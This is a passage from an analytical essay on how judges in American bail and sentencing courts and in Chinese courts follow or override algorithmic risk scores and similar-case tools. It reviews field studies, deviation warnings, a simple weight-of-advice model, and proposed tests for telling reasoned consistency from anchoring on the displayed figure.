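This is good evidence that following a recommendation doesn't protect judges from blame by the American public, but it doesn't refute Albright's explanation. Judges who believe that a recommendation protects them will act on that belief even if they are wrong. They may also fear blame from journalists, election opponents or other officials rather than the average member of the public. And in Kentucky the recommendation came from a law. Saying that the legislature recommended release may be a better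 defence than saying that a computer did, and Ozer and colleagues tested only something like the latter.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This fits the idea that judges follow a tool more closely when a visible mistake would hurt them more. But judges who fear bad publicity also have reason to detain high-risk defendants whether or not a tool recommends it.

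### Scores and sentences in Virginia

Kentucky's tool affected bail, whereas Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state built the scores into its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final decision.

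Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared offenders on either side of the cut-offs, as Albright did later. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for the longer sentencing range received sentences 34% longer than offenders just below that cut-off. The scores clearly influenced judges, although fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

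The researchers then compared sentences before and after the scores were introduced, using offenders unaffected by the change as a comparison group. For nonviolent offenders, neither the share locked up nor the average sentence changed, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, perhaps because they did not find them useful.

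Age explains part of this disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young offenders less to blame, and they continued to do so after they began receiving the scores. Relative to older defendants, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences rose by 12%. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, these increases were 15 points and 53%.

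Not all of these departures are necessarily mistakes. A risk score covers only one of the questions a judge has to answer at sentencing, and a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend but still think that youth makes prison less deserved. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that the pattern of departures suggests judges had other objectives. Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably increase across the state as a whole, but they did in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

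Sentences for sex offenders became shorter overall, although the state had intended the opposite and the guidelines used the score only to permit longer sentences. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have worked as a "political shield" that allowed judges to be lenient, but they did not test this. It is the same idea as Albright's cover, except that here a low score was apparently enough without a recommendation of leniency.

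### When judges override the tool

Judges in American bail courts often reject good algorithmic advice, whereas people in laboratory studies often followed a machine's wrong advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges frequently overrode a long-established risk tool, for defendants with both low and high scores.

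A simple count of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, since a judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge had jailed some of those people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so more lenient judges had released similar defendants, and the researchers could use those cases to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

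On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. According to *Man and machine*, the study covered only 62 judges, so the 10% who did better than the algorithm are only about six people, and their characteristics are uncertain.

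Both groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar defendants. The difference in their accuracy seems to come from how they used information that the tool did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating facts that predict more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after one of their other cases had led to an arrest for a serious violent offence, much as judges in Cook County gave longer sentences after a murder case. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less accurate ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race.

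Stevenson and Doleac's work on Virginia raises an objection to this study. They suspect that bail researchers have mistaken judges' other aims, such as sparing the young, for errors of prediction. The objection is weaker here because the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and because Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups of defendants of the same age, race or type of charge. It would be much stronger for sentencing, where no such rule limits judges to a single prediction.

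Dasha Pruss interviewed judges in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that they ignored the state's risk assessment tool at sentencing. She attributes this to the organisation around the judges rather than to simple distrust of algorithms. In a summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits it with showing how organisational influences shape professionals' resistance to algorithms and why reforms built around AI can fail. Interviews can't measure how often judges would have followed the tool under different organisational arrangements.

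### Why the average effect is small

*Man and machine*, the 2026 review, concludes that algorithmic risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. It gives most weight to the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But they did not differ significantly from judges without the tool in how often they made either kind of error, releasing someone who reoffended or being strict with someone who would not have reoffended.

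That result measures the quality of decisions more than the tool's influence on them. If a tool improves some decisions and worsens as many others, the error rates stay the same even though the tool has changed the outcomes of those cases. The 70% doesn't measure influence either, because judges may have made many of those decisions without the tool.

The review also cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies that found what it calls small reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. In a court that incarcerates 40% of defendants, that ratio would mean a fall to about 30%, which is not very small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate is unreliable.

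Albright's study, which the review does not cite, seems to contradict this picture, partly because researchers express their results in different ways. The 30% to 40% increase near Kentucky's cut-off is a rise of about five or six percentage points from a low starting rate. In Virginia, the difference at the cut-off for nonviolent offenders was also six points. Judges in the two states therefore reacted about equally strongly to a recommendation in borderline cases.

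The studies also measured different things. Most of those in the review examine the effect of introducing a whole tool, while Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky's recommendations were all for leniency, so their effects added up, whereas in Virginia some sentences became shorter and others longer, and the changes cancelled out. Albright counted decisions not to require money bail. Some defendants given money bail can pay it and go home, so these decisions can become more common without an equal fall in the jail population. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in both states had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

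This variation between judges can also create new inequality. In her 2024 version, Albright found that the lenient recommendation widened the gap between black and white defendants in Kentucky. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more black defendants responded to it less.

Some of the disagreement remains. Lenient bail in Kentucky rose by 15 points for low- and moderate-risk cases as a whole, which is more than a modest effect even if the new duty to discuss risk levels caused some of it. The Intercept (2020) reports a similar rise, of 13 points, in releases without bail in the first months. The review's conclusion holds for the average tool in the studies it covers, but it understates the effect an explicit recommendation can have.

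Even in Kentucky, judges rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases to which it applied, since lenient bail rose only from 31% to 46% of those cases. Judges could reject it with a few words on the phone. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk assessments are unlikely to bring about reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from them. A Chinese judge who has to explain a departure to a superior faces something closer to such a penalty, so American override rates are probably a poor guide to how often Chinese judges depart from a suggested sentence.

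## What Chinese judges report about following and overriding the system

Researchers who have studied Chinese courts from the inside give conflicting accounts of how much the software constrains judges. Some found judges who had to justify departures to their superiors, while others found tools that judges seldom used. Much of the reported pressure comes from deviation warnings, and its strength depends on what a judge has to do after one appears.

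### After a deviation warning

No single national procedure seems to govern what happens after a judge receives a warning. The most detailed account is Fan's (2024) *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges. Fan used court documents and interviewed court presidents, division heads and heads of the offices that monitor judges' work. These interviewees supervise the judges who receive warnings and may see the system differently from them.

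In the courts he describes, the software compares the judge's work with the court's guidance at set points in a case. If the two differ, the system issues an alert and prompts the court president or division head to step in. The guidance includes statutes, Guiding Cases and each court's own summary of good practice, including the working methods of senior judges, so a judge can trigger an alert without contradicting any statute. Some courts' systems do not alert superiors automatically.

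A judge who departs from the system's recommendation has to explain why. The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported that an inconsistency warning would require the judge to provide further explanation. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and court documents, reports that judges must justify departures to court leaders before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose a "correction". Neither source describes the form of the explanation. A sentence in a text box would take a judge little time, but a memorandum for a division head could take longer to write than the judgment in a simple case.

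A court president or division head who disagrees with the judge can ask for reconsideration, or send the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body. The committee's opinion binds the judges hearing the case. As Fan points out, this gives court leaders real control over the outcome without deciding the case themselves.

Since 2023, judges in certain kinds of case have again needed a superior's approval before they can print the judgment. The superior checks, among other things, whether the judgment applies the same standards as others. In a city that Fan calls H, a vice-president of the court reads drafts in cases with serious disagreement about the law, and division heads read a random sample of other drafts. A draft that departs from similar cases could fall into either group, even if no software had flagged it.

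A warning can affect a judge's career even when the appraisal doesn't count warnings. One city's courts use their guidance on similar cases as the standard for deciding whether a judge has made a wrong decision, so a judge there who followed the guidance presumably has a defence that one who departed from it lacks. According to Fan's *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (2024), supervision by court presidents and division heads, among other things, makes standards uniform and links case quality to personnel decisions.

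Appraisals can also discourage departures indirectly. For 2023, a court in a city that Fan calls Z set a target of 1.42 proceedings per dispute, a ratio that rises when parties appeal or refuse to comply. It gave each judge yearly targets for how often parties accept the first judgment, apply for a retrial and comply voluntarily. Judges who miss these targets lose points and the chance of an award. If unusual judgments lead to more appeals, a judge has a reason to avoid them whether or not the software flags them.

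The penalties may be weaker than they look. The head of one monitoring office told Fan that judges who perform well earn about 1,000 yuan a year more than those who perform badly, and considered this almost no incentive. Judges often take turns receiving honours, and promotion depends on many other things. Judges are formally liable for unlawful judging only if they intentionally break the law, or if their gross negligence leads to a wrong decision with serious consequences. A departure that the judge has openly explained would rarely meet that standard.

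Courts' descriptions of their own platforms are easier to find than observations of judges using them. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* (2018) announces an award for a warning system that the university's law school helped develop. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, used reports court officials wrote for other officials to study supervision platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin. He concludes that automation helps court leaders find cases that call for intervention, but he did not examine how judges use the platforms.

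| Place | Reported practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Many local courts use a system that warns of different judgments in like cases | The developer's announcement |
| Jiangxi and Yibin | Platforms help court leaders supervise cases | Official reports |
| City H | Court leaders approve certain judgments before printing | Fan's research at the court |
| City Z | Judges lose points for missing targets | Fan's research and an interview |
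| Several courts, unnamed | Judges justify departures to court leaders before proceeding | Luo's fieldwork and documents |

### Reports of strong pressure

Luo gives the strongest account of the pressure on judges. He quotes a provincial high court describing the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". He says that internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case, and that the alerts discourage judges from nuanced reasoning. He also reports that judges start from the system's recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it.

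Judges at a court in Jiangsu said that a platform offered "multiple-choice justice". The software drafts whole judgments from templates, and the judges complained that it left little room for their own views before the text became final. Templates limit what a judge can easily write, whereas deviation warnings, which these judges were not discussing, make a finished decision harder to keep. On the Shenzhen platform, by contrast, the judge decides before the model drafts the reasons.

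Luo's article briefly summarizes his research and doesn't give the number of judges he interviewed, the questions he asked or the share who felt pressured. It is good evidence that some judges have to defend departures in advance, and that some in one Jiangsu court felt constrained, but it can't show how common either experience is.

Fan describes another kind of pressure, which doesn't depend on warnings. Managers can watch a judge's work on the platform in real time without the judge seeing them, and can trace individual steps later. Courts call this "silent management". Fan argues that judges censor themselves because their work is so visible. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation rather than something judges told him.

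One of his interviews also suggests that superiors consider more than the law when they review a judgment. The head of a monitoring office said that young judges know the law well but lack a sense of a case's political and social effects, and that review by court leaders exists mainly to teach them this. A judge who wants to depart from similar cases may therefore have a sound legal argument and still fail to persuade the superior. But a superior might also welcome a departure that avoids a public controversy.

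### The claim that judges must consult AI in every case

In 2022, the press reported a much stricter rule that, if real, would prevent any judge in China from simply ignoring the software. The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese judges are supposed to consult an AI system before passing sentence and must issue a written statement if they reject its advice. EurAsian Times reported that the duty applies to every case.

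The Post's story, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (Chen), covered an article in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The article's lead author directed the Supreme People's Court's information centre. The article does not say that judges must consult AI in every case or explain a rejection. It describes systems that judges can reach from their desktops, and lists recommending similar cases as one form of "intelligent assistance", along with cataloguing files, recommending legal provisions, drafting documents and correcting errors in them.

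Other claims were also larger in the newspaper than in the journal article. Xu and colleagues claim that the system can reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but Chen reported a cut of over a third in their average workload. Xu and colleagues also claim savings in public travel equivalent to 200,000 person-years, which the newspaper gave as 1.7 billion working hours. That is roughly the total if all 8,760 hours in a year are counted. At 2,000 working hours per person per year, the saving would be 400 million hours. These changes don't show where the story about compulsory consultation came from, but they are a reason not to rely on press accounts of the article.

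The article doesn't mention a duty to follow or answer the AI, though one could still have existed elsewhere. There was good reason to mention such a duty, because the article describes getting people to use these systems as the main difficulty. It also says that courts at each level fund, build and run their own systems separately. Judges in different courts were therefore not using the same software, which makes a uniform duty less likely.

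The claim may combine several real practices. Since 2020, judges have had to search for similar cases in certain situations, and in many of these they must write a report on the search. Some courts also require an explanation after a deviation warning. Neither practice amounts to a duty to consult AI in every case. The 2024 procedures for the People's Court Case Database come closer to the claim, because they require judges to search the database. But a judge who searches a database of selected judgments doesn't necessarily receive a recommended outcome, and so may have nothing to reject.

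### Reports of weak use

The press claim is also hard to reconcile with findings from one large city at about the same time. In *智慧法院建设中的实践难题与破解路径*, Ye (2022) studied the courts of a provincial capital in western China, which he calls B. The city has over 20 million residents, and its courts received more than 600,000 cases in 2021. By early 2020, its intermediate court was running 52 software systems. The court had promoted them forcefully, and in 2017 it announced "military-style management" of the routine work. Ye concludes that forceful promotion led only to limited use.

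The head of the court's IT office said that judges made little use of the similar-case tool because it did not work well. Judges had a strong demand for similar cases, but the tool's cases were too old and its searches too imprecise, so they often had to use other providers' systems. This is one official's account, not a survey of judges, but the person in charge of a tool has little reason to exaggerate its faults.

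Low use of the court's tool therefore doesn't mean that judges ignored similar cases. A case found through a commercial database could influence a judge just as much, and the court's records would not show the search.

Ye also prints usage figures from March 2018 and February 2019 for other software, such as electronic seals and case files, but not for the similar-case tool. These figures are more mixed than his conclusion suggests, since use of most of these systems rose in most of the city's courts. They also show how misleading it can be to count the courts that use a system. In March 2018, four of the city's 21 lower courts (19%) used the electronic case-file system. By February 2019, 20 of them (95%) did, but four of those recorded fewer than ten cases each, including two that recorded only one. Use could vary just as widely among the more than 97% of Chinese courts with systems that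 push similar cases.

The software companies were part of the problem. A vice-president of the intermediate court complained that the companies had more customers than their staff could serve and did not understand the courts' work well enough. The court also wrote in a draft plan that companies did not want to adapt their standard products to local needs. A tool built for the average court may well miss facts that a specialist judge considers decisive.

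Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), who work at Shanghai's Hongkou District People's Court, described similar difficulties two years later in *从经验理性到数字理性*. They write that platforms that recommend similar cases to judges have problems with infrastructure, information processing, the governance of algorithms and the citation of cases. They propose building the data around the People's Court Case Database, improving the search model and adding a system to warn judges of deviations. If a court added the warnings before fixing the search, judges would have to justify departing from cases that were not similar.

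### Ignoring the list and avoiding the warning

Ye and Luo could both be right about the courts they studied, since their reports differ in place, time and subject. City B is in the west, while Luo's phrase about multiple choice comes from a coastal province. Ye's fieldwork ended before the 2023 reform that restored approval by superiors in some cases, and well before the newest drafting tools. Ye asked whether software helped judges, whereas Luo asked how it controlled them.

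Both could also be right about the same judge. Ye observes that court software helped internal supervision and public services more than it helped judges decide cases. A judge can choose not to open a list of similar cases, but can't as easily ignore a warning that a division head will see. The warning can influence the judge even when it is based on a poor comparison, whereas the list is useful only if its cases are relevant.

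Suppose that software predicts a sentence of 24 months and warns when a draft departs from that figure by more than 25%. Any sentence from 18 to 30 months passes without a warning. A judge who has never opened the list of recommended cases thinks that 15 months is right, but changes the draft to 18 to avoid having to explain the departure, so the defendant spends three more months in prison. This is neither anchoring nor automation bias, because the judge still thinks 15 months is right and still checks the case.

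Judges could learn the threshold after a few warnings. If many then adjusted their drafts to stay within it, court records should contain unusually many sentences just inside the limit and few just outside it. Researchers could check for this pattern if they had the system's predictions and the threshold, but no Chinese court appears to have published this data.

False alarms add to judges' work. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn in *Automating Fairness?* that Chinese courts' data are incomplete and their algorithms often untested. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft judgments are out of line with similar cases. A system that catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the other 950 would produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten warnings would be wrong. A judge might reasonably stop believing the warnings and still find it quicker to change a sentence slightly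 than to explain why the software is mistaken.

Heavy workloads make judges more likely to give in to warnings. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 51 trial and enforcement judges in northern, central and south-eastern China about shortage of time. The judges responded to the shortage by working faster and longer, and came to focus on closing cases, which the researchers consider a potential threat to the quality of decisions. The study didn't examine court software, so it doesn't show that judges give in to warnings, but a judge who is trying to close cases has an obvious reason to avoid an extra explanation or a meeting.

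A warning could also improve a decision. A judge who expects to explain a departure may compare the cases more carefully and find a better reason for it, or discover a mistake in the draft. This benefit depends on whether superiors accept good reasons and whether judges have time to write them.

### Missing override rates

An override rate would show how often judges depart from the system, but no Chinese court appears to have published one. Neither Luo nor Ye reports one, and none of the 65 indicators that Xu and colleagues list for evaluating court systems measures how often judges reject a recommendation. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of Chinese judges how often they follow or override these tools. Courts with deviation warnings may hold the records needed to calculate the rate, because their software has to compare the judge's draft with its prediction.

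A single percentage would still be hard to interpret. Suppose a system checks 1,000 drafts and issues 60 warnings. The judge changes the draft in 45 of these cases and asks to keep it in the other 15. The court's leaders approve ten of those requests. The court could correctly report an override rate of 1% of drafts, 17% of warnings or 67% of requests. None of these figures would count a judge who chose a safer sentence before the software checked the draft.

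Judges may rarely override the software because it is accurate, because they agree with it for their own reasons, or because they dare not depart from it. Frequent overrides could mean that the judges are independent or that the tool is bad. To distinguish these explanations, a court would have to publish the number of warnings, the changes judges made after them, the requests to depart from the software's recommendations, and superiors' decisions on those requests. It would also help to know how many of the original drafts other judges considered correct without seeing the software's prediction.

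### The Supreme People's Court's position

Officially, judges are free to disagree with the software. *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022) reports that the Supreme People's Court stressed the role of judges when it issued its 20-article guideline on AI in December 2022. CGTN reported that AI would not make decisions and that judges would remain personally accountable for their judgments.

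Zhang Jun, the court's president, repeated this position in his report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that courts must develop AI systems for trials steadily and prudently, that the technology must remain an aid, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin presents the speech as a warning that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness.

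AI can assist a judge's superiors as well as the judge. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 guideline set goals for 2025 that include less routine work for judges, but also better court management and clean justice. A deviation warning sent to a division head is compatible with the rule that AI only assists, because the software has not decided anything, but the judge may still feel unable to ignore the warning.

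Making judges solely responsible doesn't remove this pressure either. Judges who know that they alone will be blamed for a mistake have a good reason to check the software's suggestion. But they are also responsible for departing from it, and have to defend the departure to a superior before issuing the judgment. If a higher court is equally likely to reverse either decision, following the system is easier. It may also seem safer, much as American judges may treat a recommendation as protection from blame. The Supreme People's Court could reduce the imbalance by requiring judges to give reasons for following a suggested sentence as well as for rejecting it, but this would add paperwork, which the software was supposed to reduce.

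## Telling reasoned consistency from convergence on the display

Chinese courts don't publish how often judges override their software, but anyone with enough judgments can calculate how widely sentences vary. If the variation shrinks after a court introduces a similar-case tool, the court is likely to count this as a success. The smaller spread doesn't show whether judges compared the cases or moved towards the number on the screen.

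### Spread and shift

Imagine that many judges separately sentence the same defendant, and that the tool displays the same figure to all of them. A simple model of each judge's sentence is:

sentence = (1 − w) × own view + w × displayed value

The judge's own view is the sentence he or she would have chosen without the tool, and w is the weight of advice. If w is the same for every judge, then:

new spread = (1 − w) × old spread

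shift in the average sentence = w × (displayed value − average own view)

The spread of sentences doesn't depend on the displayed value. If judges give the display and their own view equal weight (w = 0.5), a standard deviation of 8 months falls to 4 whether the display is right or wrong. At that weight, a display 12 months below the judges' average lowers the average sentence by 6 months.

The table applies this to judges whose own views average 36 months, with a standard deviation of 8 months and a weight of 0.5. The average squared error is again the variance plus the square of the average error.

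| Correct sentence | Displayed value | Average sentence | Spread | Squared error without display | Squared error with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 36 | 24 | 30 | 4 | 64 | 52 |
| 24 | 24 | 30 | 4 | 208 | 52 |
| 24 | 36 | 36 | 4 | 208 | 160 |

Court records contain the displayed value and the average and spread of the sentences judges gave, but not the correct sentence. If the display shows 24 months, the records look the same whether it moved judges towards the correct sentence or away from it.

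Reasoned consistency can produce the same records. If judges read the listed cases and come to agree on which facts matter, their own views may move closer together. The spread could then fall from 8 months to 4 even if no judge gave the displayed number any weight.

An unchanged spread doesn't rule out influence either. Suppose the display is 24 months, and half the judges adopt it while the other half ignore it. The average weight is still 0.5 and the average sentence still falls by 6 months, but the standard deviation rises from 8 months to 8.2.

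### The case for the tools

Judges without a tool also disagree for bad reasons. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a four-year study in Nebraska in which one judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases. Studies in Massachusetts and California had similar results. *Man and machine* concludes that judges give too much weight to striking facts and often rely on information that predicts little. But the problem varies by place. Bavli and Mozer cite a study which found that damages for pain and suffering in Taiwan were largely predictable.

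Wang Yijue (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, an article on standardising sentences in the age of AI, points out that judges mostly rely on their own experience and know little about how the rest of the system sentences. A tool could fill that gap. Ryberg examines a proposal by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, which works as follows:

1. Judges record the relevant facts and the sentence in a large number of cases.
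2. In a new case, the judge enters the facts, and an algorithm predicts the sentence from what judges have given in similar cases.
3. The judge may depart from the prediction, especially in unusual cases, and gives reasons for the sentence either way.
4. The new sentence goes into the data for future predictions.

The model supports Chiao up to a point. Even when the correct sentence is 36 months and the display is 24, the average squared error falls from 64 to 52. With these numbers, the display could be almost 14 months off before it raised the error. Bavli (2018), in *The Logic of Comparable-Case Guidance in the Determination of Awards*, likewise argues that information about comparable cases makes damages awards more accurate as well as more predictable.

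Ryberg objects that past sentences may have been wrong on average. Many theorists who think punishment should be proportionate to the crime also think that courts punish much too severely. In the table's last row, the correct sentence is 24 months, but the judges' average and the displayed sentence are both 36. The average sentence is therefore 12 months too long with or without the tool. The tool shortens the sentences given by the harshest judges and lengthens those given by more lenient ones. The squared error falls from 208 to 160 only because squaring gives large excesses more weight. If every excess month is equally bad, the tool has improved almost nothing. Ryberg himself says, however, that each excess month may be worse the more severely someone is already over-punished.

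Chiao would compare the tool with what judges do now rather than with an ideal no court has reached. A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, edited by Ryberg and Julian Roberts, replies that we need to know the ideal to tell whether a change is an improvement. The reply is right about the general level of sentences, but we can identify some errors without a complete theory of punishment. If the program misses a previous conviction or counts a confession twice, its figure is wrong by its own standards.

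Past sentences can also reflect a temporary policy. Wang Yijue gives the example of England after the public disorder of 2011, when courts gave harsher sentences to deter others and the appeal court approved. A program that learned from those judgments could recommend similarly harsh sentences in ordinary times.

Feeding new sentences back into the data may gradually correct such an error, if judges keep their independence. Suppose each year's display is the average of the previous year's sentences. With a weight of 0.5 and judges whose own views still average 36 months, a display that starts 12 months too low would be 6 months too low after one year and 3 after two. But new judges probably form their views partly from the same data, and if their own average also falls, the error can last indefinitely. The data would also show a spread of 4 months where the judges' real disagreement was 8,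 so later charts would overstate their agreement.

### Changing the display, then the facts

Researchers can tell the two kinds of uniformity apart by showing judges the same case with different displays. In the model, raising the displayed value by 12 months raises the sentence by 12 × w. The change must not carry any information about the case, or a careful judge would have a good reason to respond to it. For example, researchers could give two groups the same six judgments but print a wrong average above one group's list, a mistake that a judge could find by reading the judgments.

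Several studies include versions of this test. The German dice experiment used an irrelevant number, and the Maryland worksheet errors created an accidental version in real cases. The Tsinghua lists are a less clean test because participants saw different facts as well as different sentences. Chen and Li gave Chinese judges different information about earlier decisions, as did Liu and colleagues, but nobody appears to have published a version in which Chinese judges use their own court's tool.

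Researchers running a trial in a working court also have to decide whether to randomise cases or judges. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The one judge who took part saw the score only in even-numbered cases. This design assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. But judges try to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score in only half of the cases may ignore it. The trial would then underestimate the effect of a tool that judges see every day.

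Raji and Liu model two other ways a judge's willingness to follow a tool could change during an experiment. The judge could become less willing if the tool labels too many people high risk, or after seeing it make mistakes. They tested the consequences in simulations based on the Wisconsin data, so the size of these effects in real courts is unknown. Their argument still supports assigning different judges or courts to see the display in different shares of their cases.

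The opposite test holds the display fixed and changes a legally relevant fact. Suppose a thief's repayment of the victim would lower the sentence judges would choose without the display by 10 months. If w is 0.5, the sentence falls by only 5 months. A judge who gives the displayed number no weight would lower it by the full 10. Researchers would need a comparison group without the display to estimate the full reduction, because the law rarely specifies how many months repayment should take off a sentence.

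This test detects a failure that changing the display would miss. A judge who gives every thief 24 months ignores the defendant as well as the screen. Holding the display fixed is also realistic, because a program with no field for a fact will show the same figure with or without it. Little Judge Bao, for example, would probably show the same figure whether or not the defendant had a harmless purpose.

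In the closest experiment, Greek teachers saw the same recommended grade for good and bad exercises. Because no group graded unaided, the experiment can't show how much the fixed grade reduced teachers' response to the answers. In real Chinese cases, Lin and Ma found that the prosecutor's recommendation could have less influence when the circumstances changed at trial, which suggests that judges do respond to new facts. Nobody seems to have tested judges this way with a similar-case tool. The Tsinghua researchers could do so fairly easily by repeating their experiment with one list and two versions of each case.

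### Good and bad suggestions

Judges who compare cases properly should override bad suggestions much more often than good ones. Judges who override 40% of bad suggestions and 5% of good ones could have a similar total override rate to judges who override 10% of each, but only the first group is telling good suggestions from bad.

Raji and Liu's model also helps to interpret agreement. They define a judge's responsiveness as the probability of following a suggestion when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. If a is the share of cases in which the judge would have agreed anyway and r is the responsiveness, then:

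agreement rate = a + (1 − a) × r

Chinese courts adopted 97.5% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations in 2023. If judges would have chosen the same sentence anyway in 95% of cases, they followed the prosecutor in half of the remaining cases. If they would have chosen the same sentence in only 80%, they followed the prosecutor in seven out of eight of the remaining cases.

American studies have come closest to this comparison. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did no better than chance in choosing when to override, and Maryland's judges corrected harsh mistakes more readily than lenient ones in violent cases. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia study for the point that less biased scores don't necessarily lead to less biased decisions. Overrides therefore still need to be examined even when the tool improves.

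To study sentencing, researchers first have to sort the suggested sentences into good and bad. They could count only demonstrable mistakes, such as a missed conviction, or ask a panel of judges to sentence the same cases without seeing the display. Judges at work get little feedback on whether a suggested sentence was good, so a sentencing judge may trust a bad tool for longer than a bail judge would.

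### Reasons for likeness

A judge who relies on similar cases can explain which facts they share with the current case and why the differences don't matter. The losing side can then challenge the comparison. But missing reasons don't prove that a judge merely followed the display. In the war crimes experiment, the strong precedent seems to have changed decisions that never referred to it.

Good reasons also don't prove that a judge reached a sentence by reasoning rather than by following the display. Wang Yijue reports the complaint that some Chinese judges still choose a sentence by feel and then work backwards through the steps of the sentencing guidelines until the numbers fit. Wang doesn't think this discredits the guidelines, as long as the result has a legal basis and the steps confirm it. That test may be enough to decide whether a sentence is lawful, but it doesn't show where the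 sentence came from, because a judge could work backwards from a figure on a screen in the same way.

Researchers could check judges' written reasons against the other tests. If a judge writes that two cases match because both defendants compensated the victim, researchers could give other judges the same case without the compensation. If those judges give the same sentence and still call the cases alike, compensation probably wasn't the real reason.

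The table lists the four tests and the closest existing study of each.

| Test | If judges compare cases | If judges follow the display | Closest study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the display, keep the case | Sentence stays the same | Sentence moves with the display | German dice experiment; Maryland errors |
| Change a relevant fact, keep the display | Sentence changes as much as without a display | Sentence changes too little | Greek teachers, without an unaided group |
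| Compare overrides of good and bad suggestions | Many more overrides of bad ones | Similar rates for both | American bail judges |
| Look for reasons for likeness | Judgment explains shared facts and differences | Reasons missing or fitted to the result | War crimes appeal |

### What a deviation warning penalises

Chiao's proposal lets judges depart from the prediction and expects them to give reasons even when they follow it. A deviation warning changes judges' incentives, because some Chinese judges have to explain a departure to a superior but nobody asks them to explain why they agreed.

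Suppose reading the listed cases takes 40 minutes and explaining a departure takes another 30. A judge who adopts the displayed figure without reading the cases spends no time on either. One who reads them and agrees with the figure spends 40 minutes, and one who reads them and disagrees spends 70. The warning adds work only for the judge who checked and found a problem, so it gives judges another reason not to check.

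Warnings also miss mistakes that cancel out. In the earlier example, the program predicts 24 months and accepts any sentence from 18 to 30. A judge who overlooks both a previous conviction worth four extra months and a repayment worth four fewer still arrives at 24 and gets no warning. A judge who imposes 31 months because of an aggravating fact that the program can't process does get one. Wang Yijue criticises these systems because they compare only the final sentence and can't show which part of the reasoning caused the difference. Wang also advises courts not to attach many conditions to departing from a prediction, and warns that predictions based on averages may push judges towards past sentencing levels.

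Wang sees the aim of sentencing reform as consistency of method, not identical results. Two judges who weigh the same factors in the same way can properly reach different sentences if the defendants differ. A warning based on results alone may discourage such legitimate differences.

A warning can still catch an oversight, such as a repayment the judge missed. A fairer version would have judges give reasons for a random sample of agreements as well as for departures. Judges would then know that they might also have to explain following the display, without having to write an explanation in every case.

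### Remedies and the evidence for them

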